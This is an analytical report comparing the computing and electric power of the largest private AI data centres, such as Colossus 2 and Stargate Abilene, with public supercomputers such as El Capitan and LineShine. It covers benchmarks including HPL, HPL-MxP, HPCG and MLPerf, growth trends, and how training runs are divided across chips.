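These are Epoch AI's current estimates for the five largest sites:

| Site | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 leads in both electric power and computing power, but its lead in electric power is recent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking from November 6, lists New Carlisle first by power, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946, although Colossus 2 already had more computing power. New Carlisle still has more electric power than Stargate Abilene but less computing power.

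The reason is that the sites use different chips. Based on the seven buildings that Amazon's statement covers, a Trainium2 has about 0.6 times as much computing power as an H100 and uses about 800 watts of IT power. Epoch AI assumes that most buildings at Abilene use NVIDIA's newer B300, which is equivalent to 2.5 H100s and uses about 2,040 watts. The Trainium2 therefore uses 40 percent of the B300's power for a quarter of the computing. New Carlisle may well have the most chips of any site, because its first sixteen buildings would hold about 1.1 million at the same density as those seven. Colossus 2 would have about 580,000 if its newest chips match the earlier ones.

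Some of the capacity that the table counts as present is inferred. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) has firm evidence for six of the eight buildings, because Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered them, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI compared how the last two buildings looked in March with how an earlier one had looked, and estimated that they would open by the start of November. The estimate for New Carlisle's two newest buildings also relies on a rule of thumb, and there is no direct sign yet that they are running. If all four buildings were late, Abilene would fall from second to fourth by computing power, and New Carlisle from third to fifth.

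A sudden jump in the data can come from how Epoch AI dates new capacity rather than from sudden growth at the site. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), Abilene's computing power rises from 509,000 H100-equivalents to 764,000 on October 28 and to 1,019,000 on November 1. The first increase came when Epoch AI caught up with Oracle's September statement, and the second fell on the date when Epoch AI estimated the remaining buildings would open.

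In June 2026 Epoch AI listed 760,000 H100-equivalents as already observed at Prometheus and expected 1.0 million by October. By October it had lowered its estimate of current capacity to 536,000, and it has since raised it to 770,000.

Projections are even less certain. The June list showed Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the start of July, and Epoch AI later treated it as having reached that level in mid-June. Epoch AI projects 1.82 million for the site in February 2027, and the site's latest increase covers about half of the further growth expected by then. But on a single day in October, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million.

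A forecast from a year ago suggests that the predicted sizes of AI data centers deserve more trust than the predicted dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which was very close. It also predicted that five sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Epoch's later estimates, converted with its usual ratios of facility to IT power, imply that New Carlisle reached one gigawatt in March instead of January, Colossus 2 in June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta still appear to be short of it.

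### The present ratio

Colossus 2 has 32 times the computing power of El Capitan and about 11 times that of El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER combined. Those four public machines total 131,000 H100-equivalents, or 104,000 without Aurora's integer arithmetic, which is of little use for training. Colossus 2 has 14 times the lower total. In 16-bit arithmetic, the first two ratios would still be about 32 and 11.

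If the estimate for Colossus 2 were off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the cluster would still have 23 to 45 times El Capitan's AI computing power. If only the 440,000 chips that match the company's filing were counted, it would have 24 times as much.

These totals leave out LineShine, but including it would change the comparison little. The H100 is about 30 times as fast in dense 8-bit arithmetic as in double precision. If LineShine's processors had the same ratio, which is probably too high for chips without an accelerator's hardware, the machine would add about 41,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 would still have more than eight times the AI computing power of all five supercomputers combined.

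A more serious objection is that a private site's buildings may not be networked into one machine and several customers may share them. SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic have not published how they share Colossus 2. But even a third of the site would be about 11 times the size of El Capitan.

Abilene is a clearer example because OpenAI is its only listed user. One of its eight buildings has about 127,000 H100-equivalents and 103 megawatts of IT power. That building alone nearly matches the four public machines combined, so the gap does not depend on assuming that the buildings are networked together.

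Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the computing power that the largest known training runs required, which is another sign that companies do not devote a whole cluster to one model. Many scientific projects also share each public machine, so dividing only the private site's computing power by its number of users would instead bias the comparison in favor of public machines.

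A private cluster can also span several sites. Amazon's Project Rainier, which serves Anthropic, had a million Trainium2 chips by October 2025, but Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that they were spread over three states. About half were in New Carlisle. Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained single models across several sites. If a company can do this, the size of its largest site understates the computing power it could use for one training run.

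Private AI sites vary greatly in size, and the comparison with Colossus 2 uses one at the top of the range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice El Capitan's total.

### Watts per H100-equivalent

Private sites are not much more efficient than El Capitan. The table below divides power by H100-equivalents under the 8-bit convention:

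| Machine or site | Kind of power figure | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | average draw during HPL | 650 |
| El Capitan | peak | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | IT capacity | 810 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | IT capacity | 830 |
| Colossus 2 | IT capacity | 840 |
| Prometheus | IT capacity | 880 |
| Colossus 1 | IT capacity | 1,230 |
| New Carlisle | IT capacity | 1,270 |
| Huawei Horinger | IT capacity | 2,100 |
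| Frontier | average draw during HPL | 3,300 |

The middle column matters because measured power draw differs from installed capacity. Comparing El Capitan's 650 watts per H100-equivalent during one benchmark with Colossus 2's 840 watts of capacity would make El Capitan look about 30 percent more efficient. El Capitan's peak of 790 watts is a fairer figure to use, and it reduces the difference to 7 percent. Epoch AI's estimates are not precise enough to show that a difference this small is real.

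If Colossus 2 used 60 to 80 percent of its power capacity on average, which Epoch AI considers typical, it would draw 510 to 680 watts per H100-equivalent. El Capitan's 650 watts falls in that range, but that figure comes from a benchmark and excludes the idle hours that the Colossus 2 average includes.

For some private sites, the figure in the right-hand column is partly an assumption. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site uses, it infers their type from what the company was buying at the time, then estimates their number by dividing the site's power by a standard wattage per chip. Dividing the site's power by the resulting computing estimate just returns the assumed efficiency. Colossus 2 is a better test because the company's filing gives both chips and power for its first clusters, and these figures also give about 860 watts.

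Chip generation accounts for most of the spread in the table. Frontier's accelerator dates from 2021 and gains no speed from using 8-bit numbers. Horinger runs mostly on Huawei's Ascend chips. Colossus 1 was the largest known AI machine in March 2025, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists H100s and H200s among its chips. It now needs almost 50% more power per H100-equivalent than its successor.

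Colossus 2 has 35 times El Capitan's electric power and 32 times its peak 8-bit computing speed. The difference in speed therefore corresponds almost entirely to the difference in power, and there is no sign that El Capitan uses power less efficiently.

### How the gap opened

Government laboratories had the largest AI machines until recently. Pilz and colleagues traced the change with a dataset of 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated web searches, used a language model to extract cluster names and chip counts, and checked the candidates by hand. They also calculated chip counts from the core totals on the TOP500 list. The dataset includes only systems with at least 1 percent of the computing power of the largest AI machine at the time.

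The table combines their leaders with Epoch AI's later estimates:

| Date | Largest known AI machine or site | Owner | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | public | 28,000 | 3,500 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | public | 108,000 | 6,000 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | public | 38,000 | 14,600 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | private | 25,000 | 24,600 |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | private | 200,000 | 200,000 |
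| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | private | 440,000 | 1,112,000 |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | private | about 580,000 | 1,475,000 |

The H100-equivalent figures up to March 2025 use the 16-bit convention, and later figures use the 8-bit convention. Both conventions give the same figures for the private clusters in the table.

Summit, at Oak Ridge, had 27,648 NVIDIA V100s. A footnote in Pilz and colleagues' paper lists Summit's 16-bit peak as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. The paper's table lists 3.46 × 10^18, or 125 teraFLOP/s per chip. Only the lower figure is consistent with the paper's statement that Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

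Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine, is a doubtful entry because its chips serve mainly as ordinary processors. Pilz and colleagues included it because the chips can do 16-bit arithmetic. Without it, the overall pattern would be the same, with a public machine leading in June 2023 and a private one a year later.

The actual crossover may have come earlier, because Google could have passed Frontier some time before outsiders noticed. The dataset by Pilz and colleagues covered less than 4 percent of the AI chips that Google makes for itself. Epoch AI later used satellite images to estimate that a single Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. That is more than three times the size of the largest cluster in the older dataset as of June 2024, which belonged to Meta.

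Between 2019 and March 2025 the 16-bit performance of leading private systems grew 2.7 times a year, against 1.9 times for leading public ones. The 90 percent confidence intervals, 2.5 to 2.9 and 1.6 to 2.2, do not overlap. Dividing one rate by the other gives

2.7 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.42

so the private side gained about 42 percent a year on the public side, enough to double the ratio every two years. By March 2025 El Capitan, the largest public machine in the dataset, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. Working backwards from there at 42 percent a year, the leading private system would have been about half the size of the leading public one at the start of 2019. This fits the study's finding that public systems began with a lead.

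Pilz and colleagues also separated the number of chips from the speed of each. In 8-bit arithmetic, for which their trends begin only in July 2021, speed per chip rose by about 48 percent a year in both sectors. The number of chips grew by a factor of 2.1 a year in leading private systems, but only 1.2 in public ones. The sectors therefore differed mainly in how fast they added chips. The public growth rate is based on few machines, and its confidence interval (0.96 to 1.49) includes the possibility of no growth, but even its upper end is well below the private rate.

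### Growth since March 2025

The gap has since widened faster than the study's trend. El Capitan has barely changed, while the computing power of the largest private cluster has risen from 200,000 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. In less than two years, El Capitan has gone from having 22 percent of the largest private cluster's computing power to having 3 percent.

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The newest figure, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, still fits that trend. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000, and growing from that to the newest figure in about 27 months requires a doubling time of just under seven months.

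Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of the leading systems across both sectors doubled every nine months. Their extrapolation now looks low. It projected 500,000 H100-equivalents for the leading system in June 2026 and a million in June 2027, but Colossus 2 reached more than a million in June 2026.

Some of the apparent acceleration could come from a change in what is counted. Pilz and colleagues tried to count only AI machines housed on a single campus and relied mostly on public reports. Epoch AI now groups buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart and uses satellite images to find sites that companies never announced. The broader definition raises the computing power counted for a scattered site such as Prometheus. It should matter less for the overall trend, which starts and ends with SpaceXAI's two sites in Memphis.

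The record for electric power has grown more slowly than the record for computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for electric power, or growth of 2.3 times a year, while a doubling of computing power every seven months is growth of 3.3 times a year. The difference, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more arithmetic per watt. If an owner kept a site's electric power constant and replaced all its chips as better ones appeared, its computing power relative to the leader's would still fall by more than half every year.

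### Shares of the total, and the missing systems

Companies' share of the total 16-bit computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The public share fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent, and systems with mixed ownership or funding made up the rest. Epoch AI calculates from its cluster data that total computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year for public systems and 2.7 for private ones, similar to the rates for the largest machines.

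The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes 43 percent of the H100s that Meta was reported to own and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think it covers government machines much better than private ones because governments are more open about their projects. The dataset therefore overstates the public share of capacity.

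If the dataset included every public machine but only 10 to 20 percent of all capacity, the public sector's 15 percent share of the dataset would be only about 1.5 to 3 percent of all capacity. If coverage were equally poor in both sectors, the public share would stay at 15 percent. The true share is probably closer to the lower figures, given how many private chips are missing from the dataset.

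Another error in the dataset, by contrast, lowers the public share. The dataset attributes 0.3 percent of total 16-bit performance to about 64,000 Intel Max 1550s, nearly all of them in Aurora, and 76.6 percent to 830,000 H100s and H200s. Each Intel chip therefore counts as about 5 percent of an H100, or roughly 50 teraFLOP/s. This is close to the chip's double-precision peak, so the dataset may use that rate by mistake. The chip's 16-bit peak is 48 to 85 percent of an H100's, depending on the clock speed. Correcting the entry would raise the public share in March 2025 from about 15 percent to between 17 and 19 percent. At its maximum clock speed, Aurora would also replace El Capitan as the largest public machine, with 27 percent of Colossus's performance compared with El Capitan's 22 percent.

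Counting chips sold avoids having to find each cluster. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that customers had received the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025. El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER, all running by then, together amount to less than 1 percent of that. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The ownership data exclude Intel's chips, and therefore Aurora, but including Aurora's 54,000 H100-equivalents would lower the companies' share by less than half a percentage point.

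## What benchmarks measure

The largest private clusters have no HPL scores, but scores from smaller machines with the same chips suggest that a cluster of 200,000 H100s would reach about 8 exaFLOP/s. That is slightly more than the five exascale machines combined, so a large private cluster would probably lead even in double precision.

### How HPL works

HPL gives the machine *N* equations with *N* unknowns, written *Ax* = *b*. Here *A* is a matrix of *N* × *N* numbers, hardly any of them zero, and *x* is the list of unknowns. The program first splits *A* into two triangular matrices, *L* and *U*, a step known as LU factorisation. Triangular systems are easy to solve because one equation has a single unknown and each of the others adds only one more. During the factorisation, the program swaps rows to avoid dividing by very small numbers. All the arithmetic has to be in FP64, and the score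 is

HPL score = (2/3 × *N*³ + smaller terms) ÷ run time

Owners choose *N* and usually make the matrix large enough to fill the machine's memory. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) list *N* = 37,647,359 for LineShine. That matrix takes 11.3 petabytes of memory, and solving the system requires 3.6 × 10^22 operations. At LineShine's score of 2.198 exaFLOP/s, the run lasted about four and a half hours.

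LineShine leads the November 2026 list, followed by El Capitan with 1.809 exaFLOP/s, Frontier with 1.353, Aurora with 1.012 and JUPITER with 1.000.

### HPL-MxP, step by step

HPL-MxP also solves a large system of equations to double-precision accuracy, but it does most of the work in low precision. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe the procedure:

1. Factorise the matrix into *L* and *U* in low precision, typically with 16-bit multiplications whose results the chip adds up in 32 bits.
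2. Use these rough factors to calculate a first solution.
3. Calculate in FP64 how far *Ax* is from *b*.
4. Use the same rough factors to turn that error into a correction, and add it to the solution.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the solution passes the accuracy test that HPL uses.

The single equation 3*x* = 1 shows why this works. Suppose low precision can store 1/3 only as 0.33. The first solution is then 0.33, with an error of 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01. Multiplying the error by the same 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033 and a new solution of 0.3333. The next round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the stored value of 1/3 never improves. For a full matrix, Dongarra and Luszczek recommend a method called GMRES, which computes the best combination of several corrections instead of adding them one at a time.

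The final accuracy test is

‖*Ax* − *b*‖ ÷ ((‖*A*‖ × ‖*x*‖ + ‖*b*‖) × *n* × 2^−53) < 16

where *n* is the number of equations and the double bars measure the size of a matrix or list of numbers. The factor 2^−53 is the rounding error of FP64, so a solution that is accurate only to 16 bits fails.

Refinement needs few operations. For a system of *n* equations, one round takes roughly 4*n*² operations, while the factorisation takes 2/3 × *n*³. With the 57.7 million equations that Aurora solved, each round adds about one ten-millionth to the operation count.

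The score is a fixed operation count, 2/3 × *n*³ + 3/2 × *n*², divided by the total time, including refinement. Extra rounds of refinement therefore lower the score, because they add time without raising the count. Dongarra and Luszczek caution that, because the operations differ in precision, the result is not a traditional FLOP/s figure. El Capitan scored 16.7 exaFLOP/s, the speed a machine working only in FP64 would need to solve an equally large system in the same time.

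Low precision let Aurora solve a larger problem in less time. In *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026) stored the HPL-MxP matrix in BF16, which let them fit twice as many equations as in the HPL run into about the same memory. Solving twice as many equations takes eight times as many operations, but the published scores imply that the HPL-MxP run took about 3.1 hours, compared with 4.4 for HPL.

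### Scores against 16-bit peaks

The table compares the TOP500 scores from June 2026 with the 16-bit peaks from the chips' data sheets. Speeds are in exaFLOP/s.

| | El Capitan | Aurora | Frontier | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | 1.809 | 1.012 | 1.353 | 2.198 |
| HPL-MxP | 16.7 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 7.92 |
| HPL-MxP ÷ HPL | 9.2 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 16-bit peak | 45.2 | 53.5 | 14.7 | not published |
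| HPL-MxP as share of 16-bit peak | 37% | 22% | 78% | – |

El Capitan has three times Frontier's 16-bit peak but only 1.5 times its benchmark score. Both machines use the same type of network, Slingshot-11, and a faster chip needs more data per second to stay busy. El Capitan's lead over Frontier in H100-equivalents may therefore overstate its advantage on work that spreads one problem over the whole machine.

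Aurora's HPL-MxP result suggests that it is slower than El Capitan at 16-bit work. The run used 9,500 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes. Scaling the score up to the full machine gives 13.0 exaFLOP/s, well below El Capitan's 16.7. The score is 24 percent of the participating nodes' peak at the GPUs' maximum clock speed and 43 percent of their peak at the base clock speed. A clock speed well below the maximum would explain part of the low result, but HPL-MxP cannot separate the effect of clock speed from that of the network.

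The ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL is a poor measure of a machine's low-precision hardware. Frontier's HPL-MxP score is 8.4 times its HPL score, but its 16-bit peak is only four times its FP64 peak, so faster arithmetic cannot explain the whole gain. HPL-MxP also benefits because 16-bit numbers need a quarter of the memory and network traffic of 64-bit numbers, and because the benchmark's matrix is constructed so that the program can skip the row swaps.

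SoftBank's CHIE-4, a private machine in Japan, offers a way to check comparisons between peaks. It uses NVIDIA's B200 chips, and its core total on the TOP500 list corresponds to 4,088 of them. It scored 3.3 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, 24.4 times its HPL score. That is a fifth of El Capitan's HPL-MxP score with a tenth as many chips. If a B200 equals 2.5 H100s, as Epoch AI assumes for the version in the GB200, CHIE-4 reached about 32 percent of its 16-bit peak, similar to El Capitan's 37 percent. Comparing El Capitan with newer private chips by their peaks is therefore roughly fair on this benchmark. It is unknown whether that holds for a private cluster a hundred times the size of CHIE-4.

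JUPITER's HPL-MxP score is known less precisely. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) ranked it fourth, just ahead of CHIE-4, and LineShine has since overtaken it, so its score must lie between 3.3 and 7.92 exaFLOP/s, or 14 to 34 percent of its 16-bit peak.

### LineShine, first in one ranking and fourth in another

LineShine and El Capitan have almost the same number of main chips. LineShine's core total corresponds to 45,360 LX2 processors, and El Capitan's entry corresponds to 45,000 MI300As. On HPL, each LX2 averages 48 teraFLOP/s and each MI300A averages 40. On HPL-MxP, each LX2 averages 175 teraFLOP/s and each MI300A averages 371.

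The LX2 is an ordinary processor in the sense that it runs the whole program itself, without handing work to a separate accelerator. But it has unusually powerful arithmetic units. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, infers from the published speed that each of its 304 cores completes 128 double-precision operations per cycle:

304 × 128 × 1.55 × 10^9 = 60.3 teraFLOP/s per processor

Multiplying by 45,360 gives exactly the 2.736 exaFLOP/s peak that TOP500 lists. The design also helps LineShine get closer to its peak on HPL, because the machine doesn't have to copy data between a processor and a GPU.

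TOP500 attributes LineShine's small gain on HPL-MxP to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. The machine's LX2 processor does accelerate 16-bit arithmetic, according to Lockwood, but has no 8-bit support. Lockwood describes LineShine as a traditional 64-bit machine for simulation, and suspects that the LX2's matrix units handle small, irregular matrices better than a GPU does but use more energy per operation on the huge matrices used in AI.

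These details allow a rough estimate of LineShine's size in H100-equivalents. Its 16-bit peak is 10.9 exaFLOP/s if its 16-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as its FP64, as on Frontier, and 21.9 exaFLOP/s if it is eight times as fast, as on El Capitan. LineShine is therefore equivalent to 11,000 to 22,000 H100s under the 16-bit convention and half as many under the 8-bit one. Its HPL-MxP score sets minimums of 8,000 and 4,000 respectively, because a machine cannot run faster than its peak. LineShine is the world's top-ranked supercomputer, but it probably has at most half of El Capitan's computing power for AI.

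It is also unclear whether LineShine is a government machine, although it is located at a national centre. Lockwood quotes a *New York Times* report that Jack Dongarra, a co-author of the TOP500 list, was told in China that no government money had gone into the machine. Nobody at the conference where LineShine debuted named another sponsor.

### HPCG and the limits of memory

HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient) also solves a system of equations, but nearly all the entries in its matrix are zero. Such systems are common in simulations of heat or fluids, where each point interacts only with its neighbours. The program starts with a guess and improves it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers.

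HPL can reuse each number many times once it is on the chip. When HPCG multiplies by a matrix, each nonzero entry takes up eight bytes and is used in only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip performs at most a quarter of an operation per byte. An MI300A can read 5.3 terabytes per second from memory, which limits it to 1.3 teraFLOP/s, about 1 percent of its FP64 peak. For 45,000 chips, the limit is 60 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s). El Capitan reached only 17.4 petaFLOP/s, in part because the program must also read the positions of the nonzero entries and exchange results between nodes.

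The figures below, in petaFLOP/s, come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026):

| Machine | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's HPL score but nearly matches it on HPCG. More arithmetic units would not help El Capitan much on HPCG, since its chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Aurora's HPCG score is a misleadingly low percentage of its HPL score because, as Allen and colleagues report, the HPCG run used only 4,096 nodes, while the HPL run used 9,234. Per node, the HPCG score is about 1.3 percent of the HPL score.

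AI machines are not necessarily bad at science. Each B200 in CHIE-4 averages 0.92 teraFLOP/s on HPCG, more than twice the average for an MI300A in El Capitan. CHIE-4 is much smaller, so communication slows it down less, but the fast memory that AI companies want for running models also benefits many simulations.

### Why MLPerf scores are hard to compare

MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to real AI work than HPL-MxP is. Entrants train a specified model to a target quality, and the score is the time this takes.

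Converting that time into FLOP/s requires knowing the number of operations in the run, which is not fixed as it is in HPL-MxP. A large cluster processes more training examples at once, and the model may then need more examples in total to reach the same quality, so doubling the FLOP/s does not necessarily halve the training time. Entrants can also use low precision throughout, as long as the model reaches the required quality, while HPL-MxP requires an answer with FP64 accuracy.

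The number of chips in an MLPerf entry is a poor guide to the size of a company's cluster, because entrants decide how many chips to use. Even a company's largest entry gives only a minimum size for its cluster.

### Missing machines and a record low

Most large private clusters are missing from the voluntary TOP500 list, but private ownership alone does not explain this, since some companies evidently want to be listed. Companies own three of the top ten machines: the Italian energy company Eni has the sixth and eighth, and Microsoft has the seventh, Eagle. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, complains that lower down the list are many entries from cloud and telecom companies, mainly in China, that do no real scientific work.

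Some public machines are missing from the TOP500 too. Morgan names two in China with peaks above one exaFLOP/s, OceanLight and Tianhe-3A, for which nobody has submitted official HPL results. Chinese centres had reason to stay off the list because, in Lockwood's account, any that appeared on it risked losing access to American chips. Lockwood describes a talk by James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who matched Chinese entries on the list with institutions on the US export blacklist.

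The November 2026 TOP500 list has only 27 new machines, the fewest ever. A year earlier there were 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*. The largest newcomer is HANGANG, at a public research institute in South Korea, with 0.343 exaFLOP/s. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) also reports that the score needed to enter the list rose by only 7.3 percent in six months.

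Observers explain the low number in different ways. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, blames AI data centres for taking up new hardware. ServerNews describes a mature market in which the leaders keep their places. The list's organisers, quoted in Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), point to a shift towards "AI factories" and machines that serve many users instead of setting records. Morgan had already attributed the slow growth in June more to budgets than to technology.

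None of these explanations has firm evidence behind it. *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) quotes Erich Strohmaier, who co-authors the list, as saying of the slowdown a year earlier that "we don't have proof" of the reason. The number of new entries cannot provide that proof, because a company that buys a huge cluster and submits nothing has the same effect on the list as a laboratory that buys no machine.

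### What a private cluster might score on HPL

Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100-class chips in March 2025. With the H100's double-precision peak of 67 teraFLOP/s, such a cluster would have a total peak of

200,000 × 67 × 10^12 = 1.34 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 13.4 exaFLOP/s

Its HPL score would be lower. Eagle and JUPITER provide the best evidence of how much lower, because both use H100 GPUs:

| Machine | H100 GPUs | HPL per GPU, teraFLOP/s | Share of peak | Score for 200,000 GPUs, exaFLOP/s |
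|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 14,400 | 39.0 | 58% | 7.8 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 42.5 | 63% | 8.5 |

The number for Eagle comes from its core total, which corresponds to 1,800 servers with eight H100s each. A score of about 8 exaFLOP/s would be 3.6 times LineShine's and more than the five exascale machines' combined 7.4. It would also be about 40 percent of the total for all 500 machines on the list.

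A cluster this large would probably lose more speed to communication than Eagle and JUPITER do. As HPL proceeds, the part of the matrix left to factorise shrinks. If that part has *n* rows, the multiplication work in each step is proportional to *n*², but the data to send is proportional to *n*. Halving *n* cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but the communication only to a half, so the chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Goto and colleagues measured this shift on Aurora. A single node reached 139 teraFLOP/s, but the average in a 9,234-node run was 110 per node, 21 percent less.

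If a private cluster lost another 21 percent on top of what Eagle loses, it would still score 6.2 exaFLOP/s. It would fall behind LineShine only if it scored less than 16 percent of its peak. This could happen if its buildings were not on one fast network, or if chips failed so often that no run could finish.

The run would take about two hours, the time needed to factorise a matrix with about 45 million rows at 8 exaFLOP/s. A matrix of that size would fill the cluster's memory, at 80 gigabytes per H100. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the computing time would cost about $800,000. Preparation would probably cost more. The Aurora team needed several campaigns to get from 0.585 exaFLOP/s on half the machine to 1.012 on most of it, and Goto and colleagues had to change how the nodes communicated after the program stalled at large scale.

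HPL would greatly understate the growth in AI computing power at newer private clusters. Dongarra and Luszczek note that NVIDIA reduced double-precision speed between the H100's generation and the B200's. CHIE-4's B200s average 33 teraFLOP/s each on HPL, less than Eagle's H100s. At that rate, the 440,000 chips that Colossus 2 had in June 2026 would score about 14.6 exaFLOP/s. This is less than twice the estimate for Colossus 1, although Colossus 2 had more than five times as much AI computing power.

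The choice of precision makes almost no difference to how El Capitan compares with a cluster of H100s. El Capitan's chips average 40 teraFLOP/s on HPL, and Eagle's H100s average 39. The two chips also have nearly the same low-precision peak. A cluster of 200,000 H100s would have more chips than El Capitan, which would give it about 4.3 times the speed on HPL and 4.4 times the low-precision peak.

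## Training runs on public machines

Public machines use their chips about as efficiently for AI training as the few private clusters that publish comparable figures. The best large runs on Aurora, Frontier and Switzerland's Alps supercomputer reached roughly a third of the chips' 16-bit peak. Two private results from November 2026 were 21 and 24 percent of peak, on newer chips. But the public runs were small, because research teams rarely get tens of thousands of accelerators for months. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, assumed here to be the size of a leading company's run, would take 320 days on all of El Capitan and ten days on Colossus 2.

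### How developers divide a model among chips

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, the chips calculate a gradient (a correction) for every weight, and the program adjusts the weights.

Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) count at least 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the running averages used to adjust it. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs at least 1.1 terabytes before it processes any text. Holding that much requires twelve of JUPITER's GPUs, which have 96 gigabytes each.

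Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, explain what the main ones cost:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups add up their gradients once per step, and much of this exchange can take place while the chips are still computing.
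- In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold a slice of every weight matrix. They have to combine partial results in every layer, and the next calculation waits for them. This works well only over very fast links, usually within one node or rack.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip. Little data has to move, but chips stand idle while the pipeline fills at the start of a step and empties at the end.

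Data parallelism can also be "fully sharded", meaning each chip stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest just before using them. This saves memory but adds communication.

The idle time in a pipeline is easy to estimate. If there are *p* stages of equal length and the program cuts the batch into *m* pieces, then

idle share of the step = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

A long pipeline therefore needs a batch with many pieces, and developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely without making the training itself less effective.

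### Weather and climate models on Aurora and Frontier

Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025, *AERIS*) ran a weather model with 40 billion weights on 60,480 of Aurora's 63,744 GPUs. The run sustained 10.2 exaFLOP/s, mostly in BF16, counting the time spent loading data and exchanging gradients. They report a utilisation of 38.4 percent.

That percentage depends on which peak is used. The paper gives each of Aurora's GPUs a 16-bit peak of 458 teraFLOP/s, while Intel's specifications imply 839 at the maximum clock speed. Each GPU averaged 169 teraFLOP/s, which is 37 percent of the lower peak and 20 percent of the higher one. The lower peak is more credible because it comes from the laboratory that runs the machine and is close to the rate at the GPUs' base clock speed.

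Other sizes of the same model had lower utilisation: 21.6 percent at 1.3 billion weights, 28.8 percent at 13 billion and 24 percent at 80 billion. Hatanpää and colleagues attribute the losses to the efficiency of the arithmetic routines, communication that they could not overlap with computation, and idle time in the pipeline. The formula above gives an idle time of about 12 percent for the 40-billion model, which had 20 stages and 140 pieces per batch, and 32 percent for the 80-billion model, which had 26 stages but only 52 pieces. This difference in idle time accounts for about half of the difference in utilisation between the two.

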